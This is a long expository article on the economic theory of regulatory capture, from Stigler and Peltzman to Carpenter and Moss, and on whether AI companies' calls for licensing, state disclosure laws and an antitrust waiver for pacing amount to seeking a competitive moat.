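# Regulatory capture: Stigler's theory and the charge that AI labs want regulation as a moat

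## Stigler's theory of regulation and how later work changed it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Political scientists and historians described cases of it in the 1950s and 1960s, but the best-known theory comes from the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, above all to keep out new competitors. Critics have since accused airlines, banks and oil companies of regulatory capture and, from 2023, AI companies that ask governments to regulate them.

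For most of the twentieth century, economists thought governments regulated to correct market failures, such as a monopolist overcharging, a factory polluting a river, or buyers being unable to tell good medicine from bad. Stigler doubted this because he and Claire Friedland had studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers, as Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. This raised the question of why regulation existed, and why it lasted, if it did not do what governments created it to do.

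### Regulation as something bought and sold

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries demand and political parties supply in return for votes and resources. The good is valuable because the state has a power to coerce that no private firm has. It can tax people and forbid them to trade.

An industry can profit from the state's power in four ways. It can ask for a cash subsidy. American airlines, for example, collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments up to 1968, some of it for planes that carried no mail. It can ask the state to control the entry of new rivals. It can seek rules that hold back substitutes for its product or encourage complements, which are goods people use along with it. Butter producers would like to suppress margarine, and airlines support subsidies for airports. Or it can get the state to fix prices, which firms struggle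 to do on their own when there are more than a few of them, because each gains by quietly undercutting the rest.

Industries often ask the state for limits on entry or output instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share until little remains for the original ones. A legal limit keeps the gain with existing firms. An industry would prefer cash only when new supply is slow to appear. Stigler's example was the quota system that limited American oil imports. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler dismissed the official reason for the quotas, national defence, arguing that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply because the Treasury would have kept the proceeds.

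From this Stigler hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. In economics, an entry barrier is a cost or legal requirement that new competitors must meet and that protects the firms already in the market. "Moat" is business slang for anything that protects a firm from competitors. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited road haulage, where the number of federally licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959 while the freight they carried grew immensely.

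An industry can win such schemes even though the public has more votes and loses more than the industry gains. Stigler agreed that an informed referendum would throw out the oil quotas, but nobody holds one. Spread over some 200 million Americans, $5 billion comes to about $25 a head, and few people will study petroleum policy for $25, while a refiner with millions at stake will. Voters also choose between parties only every few years, and each party offers a bundle of policies, so a mild dislike of oil quotas rarely decides a vote. But a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and cannot make up the loss with support from voters who mildly resent import quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards.

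Even a small group has to organise, and each member would prefer that the others paid for the lobbying. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups overcome this "free rider" problem. He thought it plausible that more concentrated industries can invest more in seeking legislation.

Stigler also described limits on what an industry gains from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than their output would give them in a market. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the percentage fell with each step up in size, to 3.8% for the largest. So an industry may succeed in shutting out newcomers without its biggest members benefiting most, contrary to the usual reading of his paper. Legal procedure also adds delay and expense, and the political process gives powerful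 outsiders a say in the industry's decisions, which is why railways had such trouble closing lines that lost money.

### Stigler's evidence

By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take short-haul freight from the railways. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station but 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

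To find out whether the same interests had shaped the rules elsewhere, Stigler ran a regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The outcome was each state's weight limit, and he used three factors to explain it:

- the number of trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, since farmers wanted heavy trucks and had political power
- the average length of a railway haul, since trucks threatened the railways less over long distances
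- the percentage of the state's roads with a high-quality surface, since the public would worry about damage to poor ones

All three variables had effects in the expected direction. Together they accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks (an R-squared of 0.502) and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks (0.243). Stigler overstated the six-wheel results when he wrote that all three variables were statistically significant. For those trucks, the t-value for road quality (the estimate divided by its standard error) was only 1.15, below the conventional threshold of about 2. The railway variable, which matters most for his theory, passed that threshold for both kinds of truck.

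His other test concerned occupational licensing, which makes it a crime to practise a trade without a licence. Stigler examined the year in which each state first regulated eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. If politically strong groups get licensing, states should have regulated an occupation earlier where it had more members and where those members were concentrated in big cities and could organise easily. Nine of the 22 coefficients he estimated were significant, all with the expected sign. The other thirteen were not significant and often had the wrong sign. The two factors explained a third of the variation in dates for veterinarians and less than 1% for embalmers. Stigler called these results "not robust" and partly blamed crude data.

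Stigler found slightly stronger support for his theory by comparing occupations. In 1960 the licensed professions had higher average incomes than the unlicensed ones ($8,741 against $5,768), and their members were far less likely to work for an employer. This fits the theory, because employers who must pay higher wages have good reason to fight a licensing law, while a scattered public does not. But licensing may itself raise incomes, and Stigler assumed that the income gap existed before licensing.

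### Why the industry does not get everything

In Stigler's account, a single group wins the political auction and taxes everyone else. His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman found this unsatisfactory and reported that Stigler eventually did too. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) replaced the auction with a politician who needs support from both sides.

Let *p* be the price of a good and π the profit of the firms that make it. The politician wants the largest possible majority, *M*(*p*, π). This majority shrinks when the price rises, because consumers object, and grows when profit rises, because producers are grateful. The politician cannot choose price and profit separately, since profit depends on the price and on costs *c*: π = *f*(*p*, *c*). As the price increases, profit rises until the monopoly price, then falls as customers stop buying.

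The best price for the politician is the one at which a further small increase would lose exactly as much support as it gained:

−*M*ₚ = *M*_π × *f*ₚ

The left side of the equation is the support lost among consumers when the price rises slightly. The right side is the extra profit from that rise (*f*ₚ) multiplied by the support that a dollar of profit brings (*M*_π). As long as consumers object at all, the left side is positive, so the right side must be positive too, which means that profit is still rising with price. Profit stops rising at the monopoly price, where *f*ₚ is zero, so the politician chooses a price below it.

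A politician who wants support from both producers and consumers will set the price slightly below the one that maximises profit, because a small cut from that level barely reduces profit and still pleases consumers. Suppose, for example, that a good costs nothing to make and people buy 10 − *p* units at price *p*. Profit is *p*(10 − *p*), which peaks at 25 when the price is 5. Suppose also that raising the price by one loses the politician as much support as two units of profit would win. The politician then maximises *p*(10 − *p*) − 2*p* and sets the price at 4. The price falls by a fifth, but profit drops only from 25 to 24. The industry still does very well, since under perfect competition both the price and profit would be zero.

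Depending on the weights, the price could fall almost anywhere between the two extremes. Peltzman acknowledged that his equation did not determine where, because that depends on how strongly each group responds. The model is a good argument against total capture, but it is little help in predicting how much capture to expect in a given industry.

Peltzman used his theory to predict that politicians would gain most from regulating industries whose prices start at an extreme. The price is high in a natural monopoly such as the railways, and low in a highly competitive trade such as trucking or barbering. Politicians would gain less from regulating an industry with a few large firms and a price somewhere in the middle. He also predicted that regulation would lean towards producers in a depression and towards consumers in a boom.

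### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Neither model explains much about the people who want a regulation because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, had gone to Washington expecting to teach regulators about costs. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he described his surprise that many regulators already knew plenty of economics and that people from industry did not always oppose expensive rules. Some people in industry were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

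The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign publicly for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians can satisfy both groups with one vote and defend it in public by mentioning only the Baptists. In Yandle's view, groups seeking private advantage are most successful when they can attach their demands to a real public concern.

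Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but economists and lawyers have applied it widely. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's account of working under several administrations, found the alliance in all of them, though the kind of moral argument that won varied considerably. The theory is also easy to misuse. A firm's profit from a rule is no evidence that the moral argument for the rule is wrong, so someone who finds such a firm still has to ask whether the rule is a good one.

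Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained that a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money because competition depends on a firm's costs relative to those of its rivals. If a safety requirement costs every firm $1 million a year, a company with $1 billion in sales loses 0.1% of its revenue, while a company with $10 million loses 10%. The small company must raise its prices or cut its output, and the large one can then gain customers or raise its own prices. Salop and Scheffman (1987) compared such strategies with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising rivals' costs is a more credible threat, can be profitable even if the rival stays in business, and doesn't require the firm to dominate the market already. Firms can also do this without regulation, for example by buying more of an input than they need, as the 1987 paper showed.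 Lancieri and colleagues give a regulatory example, in which Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

### Where Stigler overclaimed

Stigler wrote, in his most famous sentence, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, regard this as an exaggeration, and counterexamples soon followed. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, removing the entry controls that Stigler had described. The same period brought extensive consumer and environmental regulation, which industry opposed. Carrigan and Coglianese add in his defence that Stigler did not think every large industry gets what it wants, and said so a few pages later.

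Their criticism of his evidence is more serious, because his tests could not distinguish industry influence from concern for the public. States with long railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, which Stigler attributed to the railways' interests. But those states may have been more sparsely populated, so that goods travelled further by rail and heavy trucks endangered fewer people. A legislature that cared only about safety might then have set the same limits. Similarly, if licensing protects customers from incompetent practitioners, a public-spirited legislature would introduce it first where the occupation was large and urban, which is also what Stigler's theory predicts.

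Peltzman, too, now defends a milder version of Stigler's theory. In his essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, written fifty years after Stigler's paper, he distinguishes how regulation begins from how it later operates. Industries often resist new regulation, perhaps more often than not, as they did with the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once the rules exist, the industry learns to live with them and usually gains a prominent say in how they work. On this view, the theory is a poor guide to why regulation starts or ends but a much better guide to how it operates in between.

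Peltzman had seen this first-hand. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee that wanted to deregulate trucking and railways. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, came to explain that nearly every district had truckers and a local branch of their union, and the plan was dropped. Four years later Ford was president and made trucking and rail deregulation a priority. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and the government was paying billions to keep bankrupt railways running. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's list. Stigler's account of concentrated interests explains the 1971 defeat well but does little to explain why Ford pursued deregulation in 1975.

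### Corrosive capture and the standard of proof

All of this work concerns industries that want rules, but firms can also use their influence to get rid of them. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss describe "corrosive capture", in which organised firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. They argue that most of the recent alarm about capture has been about this kind. The weakening may come through the text of a rule, lax enforcement, or preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

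Carpenter and Moss define capture broadly enough to cover industry influence that either strengthens or weakens regulation. Regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards that of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Capture is strong when it would be better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Stigler's followers tended to treat any capture as a case for deregulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Where capture is corrosive, meaning that industry has weakened the regulation, the remedy may be a tougher rule.

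Anyone who alleges capture should, on their standard, show three things:

1. A "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account of what would serve the public that is specific enough for others to prove it wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

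Many well-known claims of capture fail the third requirement. Stigler wrote in 1975 that scholars should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. By that rule, a regulation that ends up helping large firms must have been meant to help them. Carpenter showed with a mathematical model that this inference is invalid. In the model, an honest regulator approves new products and learns from experience. The regulator knows more about older and larger companies because they have submitted more products, so it can reasonably approve their applications with less hesitation. Incumbents therefore enjoy a lasting advantage that nobody lobbied for. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model described the Food and Drug Administration's behaviour better than Stigler's theory did.

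Showing that an industry had a motive for capture is not enough to prove it either. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with them. He presumed that they now valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. That is quite possible, but Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of changing American law would explain the firms' silence equally well. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the closest thing to a proven case, but think even that case lacks enough evidence of what the airlines did.

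This is a demanding standard, and its proponents concede that it may miss real cases. The accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna, also writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, thinks it is close to unusable. He argues that firms that buy favours take care to leave no trace, and that people with different ideologies will never agree on the public interest that policy is supposed to have departed from. The first objection is weaker where firms must disclose their lobbying or put their positions in writing. The second is harder to answer. In an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggested defining the public interest as what Congress has written into statute, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That definition works fairly well for judging whether an agency has weakened an existing law, but it helps much less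 when companies lobby over a law that has not yet passed.

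## The case that AI labs want regulation to keep out competitors

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the United States Senate to license companies like his. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was less than six months old and had made the company the leader of its industry. Stigler had predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. To critics, Altman seemed to be doing that. The timing made them more suspicious, because less than two weeks earlier a memo had leaked in which a Google researcher argued that free models were catching up quickly and that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat.

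### Altman's proposal to the Senate

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman's answer, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript, had three parts:

1. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. Safety standards would include tests that a model must pass before release. One such test would check whether the model could copy itself and escape onto the internet.
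3. Independent experts would audit compliance, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer these rules. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to send Kennedy the names of qualified people. That offer would alarm anyone already worried about capture, though Kennedy had invited it. Altman also said he owned no equity in OpenAI.

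Altman said several times that the rules should spare small companies, open-source projects and independent researchers. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google, and that Congress should avoid burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to build a model. He would have preferred a test of the model's capabilities, such as whether it could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

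These remarks count against the view that Altman wanted to crush start-ups. But he also said that the computing threshold might have to fall as algorithms became more efficient, which could bring smaller developers under the licence later. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the most advanced models, Altman saw "benefits and danger". One benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. He may be right, but an incumbent would also want regulators to believe this.

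The senators were mostly friendly. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by revoking its licence, and Altman agreed.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, also supported an agency and wanted safety reviews like those for new drugs. But he warned of regulatory capture, saying the government might appear to act while achieving little, and might "keep out the little players" by imposing burdens that only big companies could bear. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead, which would allow newcomers to start without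 permission. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. IBM favoured "precision regulation", in which existing regulators would enforce rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a licence, and she later told Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. Still, Altman was not speaking for the whole industry, since IBM, one of the oldest companies in computing, had argued against the agency that OpenAI wanted.

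### Licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) discussed licensing in more detail, including requiring a government licence to release a highly capable model widely, and possibly to develop one at all. Two of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, and other contributors worked at those companies and at Microsoft. The paper noted that it did not necessarily represent their employers' views.

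Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that governments already license drug makers, banks, airlines and power plants. A licence to release a model would depend on meeting safety standards. Because thieves can steal a model before its release, a licence to develop one could require protection against theft, as well as a risk assessment before each new training run. They considered licensing appropriate only for the riskiest activities, and only where other regulation seemed inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the AI systems of 2023.

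They also wrote that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and that lawmakers should actively work against this. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. This makes it hard to accuse them of disguising a moat, but it also confirms that people inside the labs knew early on that licensing could protect the labs from competitors.

### How a licence could keep competitors out

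The basic mechanism is a fixed expense that raises rivals' costs. If testing, audits and security cost every licensed developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, a firm with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance, while a firm with $50 billion would spend 0.01%. A size threshold that exempted the smaller firm would remove this disadvantage.

Getting a licence also takes time. If a start-up spends $2 million a month and has to wait six months for approval, it needs an extra $12 million before it can sell anything. An established company can earn money from its existing products while it waits. Investors may also hesitate to fund a company that the government could bar from trading. Start-ups would face these disadvantages even if the regulator favoured no one.

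Licensing could most affect developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or modify the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check who its customers are, monitor what they do, limit how they retrain the model, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Anderljung and colleagues listed all of these as possible safeguards for a risky model, but a developer that has published the weights can't reliably do any of them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several public websites. If a licence required such safeguards, an open-weight developer might fail to qualify however much it spent. It would also have trouble paying for compliance, because other people can run its model without paying it anything.

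This would remove some of the cheapest competition for companies that sell access to closed models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug reaches the market. The article's target is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, who had called for the federal government to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The comparison works well for price competition, but it leaves out the safety argument. Unlike a dangerous generic drug, a dangerous model can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied it. Anderljung and colleagues called open models an important public good, and wanted developers to hold back only those with potentially dangerous capabilities until they could show that release was safe. The same restriction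 could therefore protect both the public and a company's profits, as the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory would predict.

### The evidence from European privacy law

Critics often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, as evidence that regulation can help large technology companies. It took effect in May 2018 and applied to firms of every size. Most websites hire outside vendors for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, many of which involve personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, compared the vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used before and after the law took effect.

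One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. The increase in concentration occurred mainly among vendors that handle personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it.

Large firms can gain from a rule they did not want. Google and Facebook were among the GDPR's main targets, and they could benefit from it without having designed it to hurt smaller advertising companies. But the result is weaker evidence for an AI moat than critics sometimes suggest. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, and lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The GDPR also affected competition by changing which suppliers websites chose to keep, whereas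 a licensing requirement would keep developers without a licence out of the market. Licensing might well have a larger and more lasting effect, but the GDPR data cannot show that.

### From Altman's critics to Sacks and Anthropic

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers to AI. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun feared that their warnings of catastrophe would lead governments to ban open models, which would leave a few companies in control of the information people see.

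Both critics had their own interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away to compete with OpenAI and Google. These interests don't make them wrong, just as OpenAI's commercial interests don't prove that Altman was insincere.

Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who has long written about big companies that lobby for regulation, objects to the word "capture" because it suggests that the public built an agency and industry later took it over. He argues that if companies write the rules from the start, there is nothing left to capture. This would make AI an exception to Peltzman's pattern, in which industries often resist regulation at first. The objection is mostly about vocabulary, since Stigler thought that industries could design regulation as well as take it over. But it also has a practical side, because rules that stop regulators from later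 joining the companies they oversee would do little about a statute those companies helped write.

*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that on 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He also held the company "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed a California AI safety law the month before.

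Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company and that Amodei rejected the charge. Sacks was alleging intent, which Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. But a company's support for a law is poor evidence of its motive, because a company that sincerely believed in the danger would support the same law.

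The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the notoriously slow state offices that issue American driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what is in it. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

### The dispute over pacing and antitrust

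Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI technology. Then, on 12 September 2026, he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slowing the development of AI. He wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, responded favourably.

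American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by rivals to release better products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel's promise to limit output. If the companies could verify one another's compliance, none could secretly break the agreement. Critics on the left and right saw it this way. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried the demand that companies stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

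Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. A company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown than its competitors do.

Supporters of an exemption cite the same competitive pressure. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, so it may be unable to pause even if it wants to. At least one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. Before the September dispute, a writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that uncertainty about antitrust law deters labs from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated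 pause carries the greatest legal risk.

Within days of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relied on public statements, including Amodei's remark about the waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit doesn't prove that an agreement existed, but it makes the companies' legal worries harder to dismiss as a pretext.

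The companies may still not need a broad antitrust exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could distinguish safety cooperation from collusion, or whether companies needed clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. According to Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. That is much narrower than permission to agree on when to release new models.

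A cartel also differs from a moat because it doesn't keep newcomers out by itself. If four companies agree to slow down, a fifth can catch up unless the government restrains it too, through licensing or something similar. The antitrust waiver alone is therefore better evidence that the leading labs want relief from competition with one another than that they want to keep others out.

### Why AI safety rules may be easy to capture

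The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are unusually easy to capture because the technology changes rapidly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. This argument depends less on anyone's motives. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Metcalf to warn that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, a harm that is harder to see and lasts longer.

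Each of these conditions helps large companies influence regulation. When the technology changes quickly, regulators have to keep revising their rules, and companies can lobby over each revision. When only the developers understand a model well, the regulator must ask them which tests are meaningful. A handful of rich companies can also organise more easily than thousands of start-ups and users, as Stigler's theory suggests. Even supporters of regulation accept much of this. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator without enough expertise could be captured, and suggested consulting a wide range of interest groups and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who favoured strong enforcement, told the witnesses that they would "run circles around" any agency without enough money and scientists.

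Metcalf's argument applies more strongly to licensing than to disclosure rules. A licensing agency has to judge whether each model is safe enough, so it depends heavily on knowledge that the companies hold. A rule that makes companies publish their test results or report accidents gives some of that knowledge to outsiders, and it gives officials less power than licensing does to decide who may compete.

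## The case that the charge does not fit AI regulation

The frontier AI laws that American states have passed so far mainly require disclosure, and their heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers. California, New York and Illinois each have such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Defenders of the labs cite these laws, arguing that a company trying to keep start-ups out would have little reason to support a law that exempts them.

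### Exemptions for small developers

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a "frontier model" or started to train one. The California Department of Technology gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training and the developer's later modifications. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

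New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds, which the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets out. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, so a large company cannot avoid the law by training its models in a small subsidiary. A developer that exceeds the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold still has some duties. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contain most of the rules, and the bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds incident reports and penalties.

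| Duty of a frontier developer in New York | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
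| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties for violations | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later one |

The basic facts include a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a developer can put them in the documentation it already publishes. California also requires a basic report from every frontier developer, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The state's penalties apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

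New York's registration rule resembles a licensing requirement, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without registering. But the form asks for names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and officials do not judge whether the model is safe. The rule also applies to established companies and spares newcomers, whereas the entry controls Stigler described did the opposite.

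The European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, in a tier for "systemic risk". The think tank Third Way notes that the European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the tier because of its capabilities. The tier has no revenue exemption, so it spares small developers only if they cannot afford that much computing power.

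In the earlier example, testing, audits and security cost every developer $5 million a year. If firms with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, the firm earning $20 million pays nothing instead of a quarter of its revenue, and a firm earning $600 million pays about 0.8%. No firm pays more than 1%, the share for a firm right at the threshold.

Critics can reply that the firm earning $600 million is more likely to challenge the leaders than the one earning $20 million, and that it still pays over eighty times as large a share of its revenue as the firm with $50 billion. That is true, but a cost below 1% of revenue is unlikely to decide which of them survives.

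Thresholds can also change. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider the views of industry, which gives companies a regular opportunity to lobby. But only the legislature can change the law, and the department is instructed to keep the more heavily regulated category for "well-resourced" developers. Gradual expansion is more likely to come from leaving the computing threshold unchanged, because more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

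Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint. RAISE exempts academic research at New York's universities and Empire AI, a public research consortium, but not companies that publish their weights. In Europe, open-source models are exempt from documentation duties unless they fall in the systemic-risk tier. Still, RAISE does not require developers to monitor users or withdraw a released model, neither of which an open-weight developer could do. The security practices in its safety framework concern unreleased weights. A start-up that lightly modifies someone else's open model also appears to be exempt, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used the threshold amount of computing power.

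### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI companies as entities, much as American law regulates many banks and insurers. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They argue that a high enough threshold would spare start-ups and reduce regulation's tendency to concentrate markets.

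Their main objection to computing thresholds is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more computing time for each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A computing threshold can therefore miss a capable small model while covering a growing number of ordinary models. The threshold is also hard to define. For example, the law has to specify whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.

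The choice of threshold also affects how well a rule would work as a moat. A challenger crosses a computing threshold when it trains a model large enough to compete, possibly before it has sold anything, but it crosses a revenue threshold only after it has won customers. A spending threshold would cover a rich start-up with no sales, but not a company that had found a cheap way to compete. A revenue threshold protects incumbents least of the three, and California and New York use one for their heaviest duties.

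Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat such subsidiaries as one company. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers far behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and say that if it happened, strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models could be necessary, at serious risk to personal liberty.

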